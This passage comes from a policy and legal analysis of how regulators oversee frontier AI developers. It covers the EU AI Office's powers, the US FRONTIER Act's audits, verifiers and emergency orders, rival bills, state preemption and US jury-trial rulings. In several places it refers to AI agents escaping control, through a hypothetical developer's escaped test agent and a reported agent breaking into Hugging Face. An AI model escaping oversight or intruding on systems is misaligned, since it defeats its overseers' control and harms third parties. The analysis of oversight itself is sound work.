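The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. It may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The order can keep a model off the market, so it could prevent an irreversible release.

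This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release in advance, and it may not be legally secure. The power appears in the Commission's procedural regulation, whereas the Act directs the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that Parliament and the member states never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that an emergency order only lets it do so sooner. The regulation also sets no maximum length for an emergency order and no specific penalty for ignoring one. The first developer to receive such an order will have good reason to challenge it in court on these points.

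The October draft would apply similar procedures to AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for fines, with a ten-year cap, and that companies would see the file through outside advisers. The Commission set a comment deadline of 9 November 2026 and planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. The draft carries a notice that the Commission has not adopted or endorsed it.

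### How the Omnibus divided the work

The AI Office has always supervised models, and the original Act also gave it some powers over systems that a developer builds on its own model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, expanded the office's role in supervising systems. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the office now has exclusive competence over systems built on a developer's own model, including those built by another company in the same group. It is also the sole supervisor of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

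If one company makes both a language model and a chatbot built on it, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated firm uses that model in software for screening job applicants, a national authority supervises the software, while the AI Office still supervises the model. National authorities also supervise some systems even when the provider built the underlying model. These include systems for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide.

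A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The office must answer within four months and give reasons if it declines. Article 88 also lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over models, but sets no deadline for a reply.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger investigative powers over AI systems than it has over models. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep data, a power that Engler found many American agencies lacked. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar powers for models. If Northgate deleted its test logs before receiving a request, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer, but it would have had no clear power to stop the deletion.

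For AI systems, the AI Office can send either a simple request or a request by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it must not give false or misleading information. A request by decision is binding, and the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice. For models, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, which the developer must answer.

| | Models | Systems under the AI Office |
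|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Always binding | Voluntary, or binding if made by decision |
| Entering premises | No express power | Yes |
| Ordering a company to keep data | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for refusing a binding request | 3% or €15M | 3% or €15M |
| Maximum fine for a false answer | 3% or €15M | 1% or €7.5M |
| Daily penalties | No clear power | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
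| Procedural rules | In force | Draft in October 2026 |

The fines for AI systems have the flaw that Christoph mistakenly found in those for models. A company that refuses a binding request risks a fine three times as large as one that answers it falsely. If the truth would reveal a serious breach, the company can expect to pay less by lying convincingly, at least when the AI Office is unlikely to discover the lie.

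Daily penalties fill the gap that Article 101 leaves for models. Article 75c lets the AI Office use them to enforce inspections, binding requests, corrective orders and commitments. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a penalty of 5 percent of average daily turnover is about $2.7 million a day. The developer in the earlier example earned about $1.7 million for each day it kept its model on sale, so it would lose money by ignoring an order.

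The stronger powers might also help the AI Office investigate models. Many frontier developers sell chatbots built on their own models, and the office can use information from a system investigation for any purpose under the Act. An inspection of a chatbot could therefore produce evidence about the model inside it. But the office would need a real reason to investigate the chatbot, and a court might throw out the evidence if the inspection was only a pretext for investigating the model.

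Member states were wary of giving Brussels this much power. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that they added restrictions during the negotiations. In the final text, the AI Office cannot use a general power to get around a limit on a specific one. It must also notify a country's national authority before restricting a system there.

*Article 70* of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 70 AI Act Designation of national competent authorities*). Their governments must give them adequate money, equipment and expert staff, and must review their needs every year. The article does not require a fixed term for the head of an authority or a separate budget, though EU data protection law requires both for privacy regulators. Given Hanretty and Koop's results, omitting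 these requirements from the AI Act was probably a mistake.

### Who checks the AI Office

A developer can challenge a decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court can review a fine in full and cancel, reduce or increase it. Bringing a case does not automatically suspend the decision, so an order to withdraw a model stays in force unless the Court pauses it. This rule settles one of the main questions in Northgate's appeal in favour of the oversight body.

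National judges have a limited role when the AI Office wants to inspect a system developer's premises. Where national law requires a warrant, a judge checks that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask why the office suspects a breach, but cannot demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the office's decision was lawful.

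The European Parliament can question the responsible commissioner, and it shares control of the EU's budget with the member states. It cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office, though it can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Few members would remove the EU's executive over one badly handled AI case, so this power does little to punish ordinary failures. A regulator that can only shut a service down has the same problem.

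The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office, issues reports and recommendations rather than binding judgements, despite its name. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about poor administration by EU institutions, such as an unexplained refusal to release documents. Any EU citizen or resident can complain, but the Ombudsman cannot overturn decisions.

These two bodies matter most when the AI Office does nothing, because such cases seldom reach a court. A company that builds products on someone else's model can apply pressure more directly by complaining to the AI Office about the model's developer. If the Commission opens proceedings because of that complaint and later wants to close them without a fine, it must first hear the complainant's views. The procedural rules for models give the public no comparable right.

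### Inside the Commission or outside it

The AI Office has its own name and tasks, but in law it is part of the Commission. The definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review* makes every reference to the office in the Act a reference to the Commission. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, and Article 88 preserves its right to organise its own departments. The Commission could therefore merge the office into another department or move its staff.

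The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, so the office has some formal independence from member states, but it has much less from the commissioners themselves. They also try to attract investment, propose changes to the AI Act and, unlike an agency responsible only for AI, negotiate trade agreements. A foreign government that wanted to protect a developer could threaten tariffs on European cars, and the commissioners would have to consider the car industry when deciding whether to fine the developer.

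The Commission proposed the Omnibus partly to cut companies' costs, and The Next Web reported that the EU had agreed to cut back parts of the Act just as its enforcement powers were taking effect. But the same amendments gave the AI Office the power to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties. They are evidence that the Commission balances enforcement against other goals, but they do not show that it has dropped a case under pressure.

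Majone argues that independence makes long-term promises believable, which supports creating a separate agency. Parliament and the member states could give the agency a protected budget and a head with a fixed term, and let it decide cases without the commissioners' approval. One precedent is ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, which supervises and fines credit rating agencies.

The first reply is that a separate agency would be weaker. The largest developers have more money than any agency would, and some have their governments' support. The Commission also runs EU trade and competition policy, which gives its fines more authority and lets it respond if another country retaliates. A small agency would have to ask the Commission for help.

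Staffing is another reason to keep enforcement inside the Commission. Christoph notes that the Commission's platform regulators drew on years of experience in competition cases and had more people than the AI Office, which looks understaffed for its tasks. The office can borrow lawyers and investigators from related departments. A new agency would have to recruit its own while competing with AI companies for the same experts, and could easily lose several years. Christoph also argues, rightly, that central enforcement avoids the uneven results of leaving privacy law to national regulators, but a single EU agency would have the same advantage, so this is not a reason to prefer the Commission.

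The legal obstacle is more serious. Since the *Meroni* judgement of 1958, the Court of Justice has not allowed EU institutions to hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. It relaxed this position in 2014, when it upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban certain financial trades in an emergency, on the grounds that the law set precise conditions for such bans. An AI agency could probably fine a developer for missing documents. Deciding whether a model poses enough systemic risk to justify withdrawal requires much more judgement, so the Commission might have to keep the final decision. That would expose the cases where independence matters most to political pressure.

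Keeping the office inside the Commission, with stronger protections, looks like the wiser choice for the next few years. The head could have a fixed term, and the office could have a budget that commissioners cannot cut during the year. Commissioners who rejected a sanction the office had recommended could be required to publish the recommendation and their reasons, with trade secrets removed. They could still be lenient for political reasons, but Parliament would know. The Commission could adopt these protections itself, but it could also abolish them, so Parliament and the member states would need to write them into the Act.

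The Omnibus promised the AI Office "adequate resources", but it left the amount to the normal budget process and added none of these protections. The next scheduled opportunity to consider them is a review due by 2 August 2028. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess whether the office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it, and report to Parliament and the member states. Because the Commission will be judging one of its own departments, Parliament has good reason to seek a separate assessment from the Court of Auditors too.

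## Legal texts: American bills and state laws

Congress has not yet passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the US House on 23 July 2026. In the European Union, the Commission investigates model developers, decides whether they have broken the rules, and fines them. The bill would divide this work among several bodies. A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules, private firms would inspect the largest developers, attorneys general would sue for penalties, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model.

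### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's law. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending, both totaled over three years and across affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
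| Large | Over $50M | At least $1B | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Over $5B | At least $10B | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table. Because a developer must pass both tests to move up, a company that has spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing stays in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework, however dangerous its model. The Under Secretary could not correct this, because the bill allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

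A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Loss of control over a model counts as a serious incident, with no exception for tests, so Northgate would have had to report its agent's escape. If the escape put anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, Northgate would also have had to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

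If Northgate did not report the escape, its engineer could do so confidentially to the Under Secretary, as could any member of the public. But the bill does not protect the engineer from dismissal. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June did protect employees and contractors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticised the July bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This criticism is slightly too strong because the bill lets people report incidents confidentially, but an engineer who knew that Northgate had skipped a required test would have no such channel. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has been in committee since May 2025.

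### The annual audit and the licensed verifier

An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie any payment to the audit's result. The developer must publish the report, with sensitive details removed, within 30 days of receiving it.

A developer can pass this kind of audit by keeping weak promises. The Under Secretary is supposed to prevent weak promises by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* presents these requirements as binding, but the bill itself is less clear. Its penalties for large developers apply to breaches of section 4, which has its own list of what a framework must contain and does not mention the Under Secretary's requirements. A developer could therefore argue that it cannot be penalized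 for a framework that falls below the minimum.

Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough, including those for models the developer uses only internally. It can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate over the findings before the Under Secretary sees them.

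The standard it applies is lenient. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In the earlier example, a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $150 million safety measure would halve that chance. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the model's benefits are worth $5 billion, it passes without the measure, even though the measure would prevent $500 million of expected harm. A better standard would also depend on whether a further precaution is worth its cost.

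If the verifier concludes that a model's inadequate precautions pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It may choose whether to report other violations to the attorneys general. The 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a verifier reluctant to upset its client can delay the referral by continuing to study the problem. The Under Secretary can apply some pressure by ordering an extra assessment at any time.

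### Who can sue for penalties

The Under Secretary cannot fine anyone. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports, must sue the developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. Either can also ask for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. This gives the courts a larger role than in the EU, where the Commission imposes a fine and the developer must then challenge it. It also avoids a constitutional dispute over penalties that American agencies impose themselves.

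A penalty of $1 million a day is small for the largest companies. It would take 600 days to reach the $600 million that the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The penalty for a single violation lasting 180 days would not deter the developer in the theory section's example. Several violations at once would raise the total, so Northgate might face $2 million a day for breaking its framework and concealing the escape. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI face a penalty of only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for failing to register.

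State attorneys general make it harder for a company to benefit from federal leniency, because they can sue too. If the federal government and one state each have an independent 30% chance of suing over a breach, the chance that at least one of them sues is 51% (1 − 0.7²). A state attorney general from the party opposing the president may be particularly willing to sue when the federal government wants to protect a company.

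However, a state cannot sue over a violation already part of a federal case, and if the federal government sues after the state does, the state's case stops. It resumes only if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An Attorney General friendly to the defendant could therefore file a case and settle it on lenient terms, leaving the state with little or nothing to pursue. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a judge to hear the state's objections before approving such a settlement.

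### An emergency order, step by step

The Secretary of Commerce holds the power to stop a model and must consult the Under Secretary, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. An order can apply to development, release or internal use, and covers developers of all three tiers.

**1. Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem first. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

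**2. Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has the burden of showing adequate evidence for it. But a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may preside, so the department is reviewing its own order.

**3. Final order.** To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding on the current facts each time.

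**4. Court review.** The developer can challenge the final order only in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and appeal only to the circuit court there. The district court must set a timetable within 10 days of the filing. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

**5. Enforcement.** Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Attorney General can also get an injunction without showing irreparable harm, which other litigants usually must show. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs others to do so, faces up to 10 years in prison.

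The provisional restriction lapses if the Secretary acts too slowly. If the developer requests a hearing on the last possible day, the Secretary must decide by day 40, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. The Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the hearing and before the provisional order lapses. If the Secretary does not do so in time, imposing another provisional order requires new facts.

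The developer would object mainly to the wait for a judge. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If a model earns $50 million a month, a mistaken order could cost the developer $75 million over 45 days without any ordinary court review. ARI's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, places tighter limits on the government. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

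The ARI version is better for most cases because a judge sees the evidence while the company can still recover its losses. But officials may need more than three days to analyse an unfamiliar model. A possible compromise is to keep the 45 days but let the court suspend the order earlier if the Secretary has no plausible evidence.

The penalties for disobeying the order are much higher than those for ordinary violations. At $10 million a day, they would cost the same developer far more than it earned by keeping its model on sale. The order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape it by releasing a slightly different version, but it could do little about weights that others had already downloaded.

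### Who checks the officials

The Secretary must send each emergency order to four congressional committees within three days, and report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The committees also receive provisional orders, which the Secretary does not have to publish. They cannot cancel an order, but they can question the Secretary while it is in force. They will learn less about a Secretary who ignored a verifier's warning, because the reports cover orders and court cases. Congress could fill this gap by requiring the Secretary to list every referral and explain each decision not to act.

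The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report every year on the market for verifiers, including how many there are, whether they have enough capacity, and how independent they are from the AI industry. This is useful because the whole inspection system depends on those firms. The report would not have to cover how well the Under Secretary supervises them or how often the Attorney General sues, though Congress could ask GAO to study both.

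The Under Secretary has very little formal independence. The Secretary of Commerce appoints this official without the Senate approval that most under secretaries need. The bill sets no fixed term and gives no protection against dismissal, though the courts might not allow such protection anyway. A Secretary who promotes American exports could therefore dismiss the official who regulates one of the country's leading exporters. This arrangement makes it easy for voters and Congress to know whom to blame, but it weakens the long-term commitment to enforcement that Majone thought independent agencies could provide.

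Funding is another weakness. The June draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill funds the Under Secretary only through fees that pay for the register, so Congress would have to separately fund the skilled staff needed to license verifiers and read their reports.

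The bill would, however, make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on unspecified criteria, and LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that such interventions may lack a sound legal basis and give companies no due process. The clause would let a developer ask a court to block such an informal ban. Officials might evade it by citing another reason, such as trade policy, although it also covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk.

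### Between a recommendation and a shutdown

If a verifier tells a very large developer that its test environment is insecure, but the danger is not yet imminent, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has another week to judge whether that is enough, and the developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary. The bill does not clearly require the developer to fix the problem. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment, but if the result was the same, the developer could again give an inadequate answer.

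Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verifiers, welcomed the bill but criticised this gap. It wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The criticism carries some weight because Fathom supports the bill.

There are some partial remedies. If the developer has broken a promise in its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty and an injunction. The developer must also publish the verifier's report, with redactions, so customers and investors may press it to act. The Secretary could also read the emergency power more broadly than Fathom does. The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a dangerous weakness arguably creates a present risk long before any harm. But the Secretary would then be using the most severe sanction to get an ordinary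 repair, and would probably have to defend that choice in court.

The bill lacks a corrective order, which sits near the bottom of the ladder of sanctions set out earlier. Congress could let the Under Secretary make a verifier's recommendation binding after hearing the developer's objections, with the existing penalty of $1 million a day if the developer refuses to comply. The developer could challenge the order in court, and most disputes would never reach the Secretary. The EU's Article 93 already grants a similar power, though with awkward conditions.

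### The dispute over private verifiers

The case for private verifiers starts from doubts about a central regulator. A single agency may choose the wrong tests, struggle to hire experts, or let one company or political party influence the whole system. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the level of safety companies must achieve and license private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of achieving it. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

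Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a similar bargain, with the attorney general designating the private bodies. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it requires very large developers to join.

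Fathom likewise argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government revoked the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. This is plausible if verifiers compete to find faults, but they may instead compete to please the developers who choose and pay them. American aviation regulators faced a similar problem when they relied on Boeing to check parts of its own aircraft.

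Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients. If it writes a harsh report, it loses one client with probability q. If it writes a lenient report, it loses its licence, and therefore all its clients, with probability p. The verifier gains from leniency when pn is less than q. If q is 0.3 and the verifier has three clients, the chance of losing its licence must be at least 0.1 to remove the gain from leniency. If it has only one client, the chance must be at least 0.3. Very few companies will reach the bill's top tier, so many verifiers may depend on one or two clients.

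The bill has some protections against this. Applicants must prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate precautions. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the fault, recommended an adequate remedy, and was ignored. This gives verifiers good reason to record every serious problem they find, even if the client objects.

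Other parts of the bill weaken these incentives. It bans performance-related pay for the annual auditors but leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. It has no clause to stop a developer from dismissing a verifier after a critical report. It also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. For example, a hospital that lost its records and equipment because of a careless assessment could not sue the verifier.

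The practical case for immunity is that a verifier with $50 million in assets could never pay for a catastrophe, and few firms might enter the market without protection. But with immunity, the threat of losing a licence would be almost the only thing making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", as Fathom promises. That threat depends on an Under Secretary with enough staff to notice bad work and enough freedom to punish it, so private verification can reduce the number of government inspectors needed but cannot replace them all.

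ARI would start with government inspectors because no healthy market for verifiers exists yet. Officials would examine every developer in the first phase. In the second, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier, and in the third, the government would assign it another. The government would still do some examinations itself and would always decide whether a developer's framework was adequate. ARI thinks officials can keep up with the science but may be unable to inspect a growing number of companies without help.

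This is the safer arrangement if the government can recruit the inspectors. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Congress wants private verifiers from the start, it could at least have the Under Secretary assign them and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers could then no longer reward lenient verifiers by renewing their contracts, though verifiers might still hope for other work from the industry.

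### Rival ways to stop a model

Several other proposals would let the government stop a model, but at different times and through different officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security this power, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would pause advanced development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

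| Proposal | Who decides | When it can stop a model | Limits on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | When catastrophic risk is imminent | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days; one court reviews final orders |
| ARI plan | Senior officials named in the law | When severe harm is present or imminent | 72 hours unless officials ask a court for more |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | Must consult Commerce and intelligence officials |
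| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Before release or after a major change | 30-day review, with one possible 30-day extension |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress first, then a new department | From the start, for all covered development | Pause ends when the department and its rules are ready |

Lieu's bill has the largest daily penalties, at up to $2 million for ordinary violations and $20 million for defying an emergency order. But it may not cover incidents like the one that gave it momentum, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other companies or people. The FRONTIER Act is stronger here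 because its emergency orders and incident reports both extend to internal use.

Gottheimer's bill comes closest to requiring approval before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, which removes the main advantage of an approval system. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but it would be reasonable to give the NSA more than 60 days for a model that showed signs of serious danger.

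The Sanders-Casar bill would penalize individuals more directly than the others. Someone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and other people could be banned from the industry for 10 years. The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it would affect many more developers.

A Trump administration executive order of 2 June told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly rules out using this framework for compulsory licensing or approval. A developer can therefore decline without breaking the law, as it can with Britain's AISI.

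### State laws and the future of the bill

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed their own frontier-AI laws. DLA Piper notes that the federal bill borrows heavily from these laws and that only the Illinois law requires third-party audits. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The federal bill's daily penalties could be much larger. Concealing an incident for 100 days could cost a developer $100 million under the bill, but no more than $1 million in California if a court treated the concealment as a single violation.

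The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the three state laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors from harm. Supporters of this preemption want developers to face one set of rules instead of fifty. If the federal regulator were weak, however, oversight would have no independent state system to fall back on. State attorneys general could still sue, but only under the federal rules.

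The timing could also create a gap between state and federal rules. The preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If the bill took effect on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, while the first federal frameworks would not be due until 1 March 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready, which one sentence in the bill could do.

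States have resisted preemption since the June draft, which proposed a three-year freeze. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier-AI bill had died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The July bill covers fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but its preemption would be permanent.

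The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee session in September to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 18 November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

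The midterm elections of 3 November changed the negotiations by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would create "a federal floor", overriding weaker state laws and leaving stricter ones in place. A week later, she had not released the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

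Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him. A federal floor would keep the states as enforcers alongside the federal government, but it would remove much of what Republicans and developers hoped to gain from the bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

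## Court rulings: what judges allow a regulator to impose

A developer can challenge a sanction in court on four grounds: the regulator had no legal power to impose it, the procedure was unfair, the evidence was too weak, or the amount was out of proportion to the breach. Northgate's appeal raised all of these except weak evidence.

The standard of review determines how closely a judge examines each point. A court that reviews a question *de novo* decides it afresh. Under a deferential standard, the court asks only whether a reasonable regulator could have reached the same answer on the same evidence. A borderline test result might therefore support a fine under a deferential standard but not under *de novo* review.

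### Fines and the right to a jury

The leading American case on who may impose a fine is the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, who ran two investment funds, and his firm of misleading investors about the funds' strategy and who audited them, and of inflating the funds' value to collect higher fees. The SEC could have sued in federal court, where a jury would have decided the facts. It chose its own tribunal, where an official it employed heard the case under the SEC's own rules of evidence. The agency then fined Jarkesy and the firm $300,000 and barred him from the securities industry.

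The Court held, by six votes to three, that the defendants in the SEC's case had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "Suits at common law", which cover the kinds of claim that English courts of law traditionally heard. The case qualified mainly because the SEC sought a fine meant to punish and deter, and only courts of law could impose such a penalty. The charge also closely resembled ordinary fraud.

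Congress can still let agencies decide some matters without a jury, including customs and immigration. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. The Court distinguished that case in *Jarkesy* without overruling it.

An AI agency might therefore be able to fine a developer without a jury for reporting an incident late, since the common law had no such duty. It would probably need a jury to punish a developer for telling customers that a model had passed a test it never took, which is close to fraud. A duty to take reasonable precautions is harder to classify because it resembles the common-law duty not to be negligent. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication*, the chief justice seemed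 to discard *Atlas Roofing* even as he distinguished it. Congress would take a considerable risk by relying on *Atlas Roofing* for all its AI fines.

*Jarkesy* is less of a threat to corrective orders than to fines. Historically, injunctions came from courts of equity, which sat without juries, and an order to suspend a model looks much more like an injunction than a fine. An AI agency could probably still issue such an order after its own hearing. This isn't certain, because the lower court had thrown out the SEC's whole order, including the ban on Jarkesy, and the Supreme Court affirmed that judgement.

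### A fine that nobody has to pay yet

Two years later, the Court considered a system in which a jury is involved only at the end. AT&T and Verizon had sold their customers' location data, through intermediaries, to companies that provided services such as roadside assistance. One company, Securus, gave police officers access if they uploaded a warrant or similar authorisation. In 2018, news reports revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained data by uploading irrelevant documents.

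In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million after deciding that they had not taken reasonable steps to protect customer data. Both carriers paid and then appealed, arguing that they should have had a jury trial. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine, while another upheld Verizon's.

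In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court settled the conflict in the FCC's favour by eight votes to one, but only because the FCC's orders did not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets, charge interest or penalise it for not paying. It also cannot hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings, though it can consider the same facts again. To collect the money, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings. The Court reasoned that the Constitution requires a jury before a company must pay, but does not specify at what stage of the dispute.

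The carriers replied that they could not realistically refuse to pay, because an unpaid order would damage their reputation and their relationship with the FCC. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, noting that any lawsuit can damage a defendant's reputation and that the law already allows longer sentences for criminal defendants who insist on a trial.

Justice Thomas agreed with the Court about the right to a jury but dissented from the result. The FCC had told the carriers to pay within 30 days and had denied that they were entitled to a jury, so he thought they deserved a chance to start again. The majority did not decide whether the carriers could get a refund. It sent AT&T's case back to the lower court, while Verizon lost its appeal.

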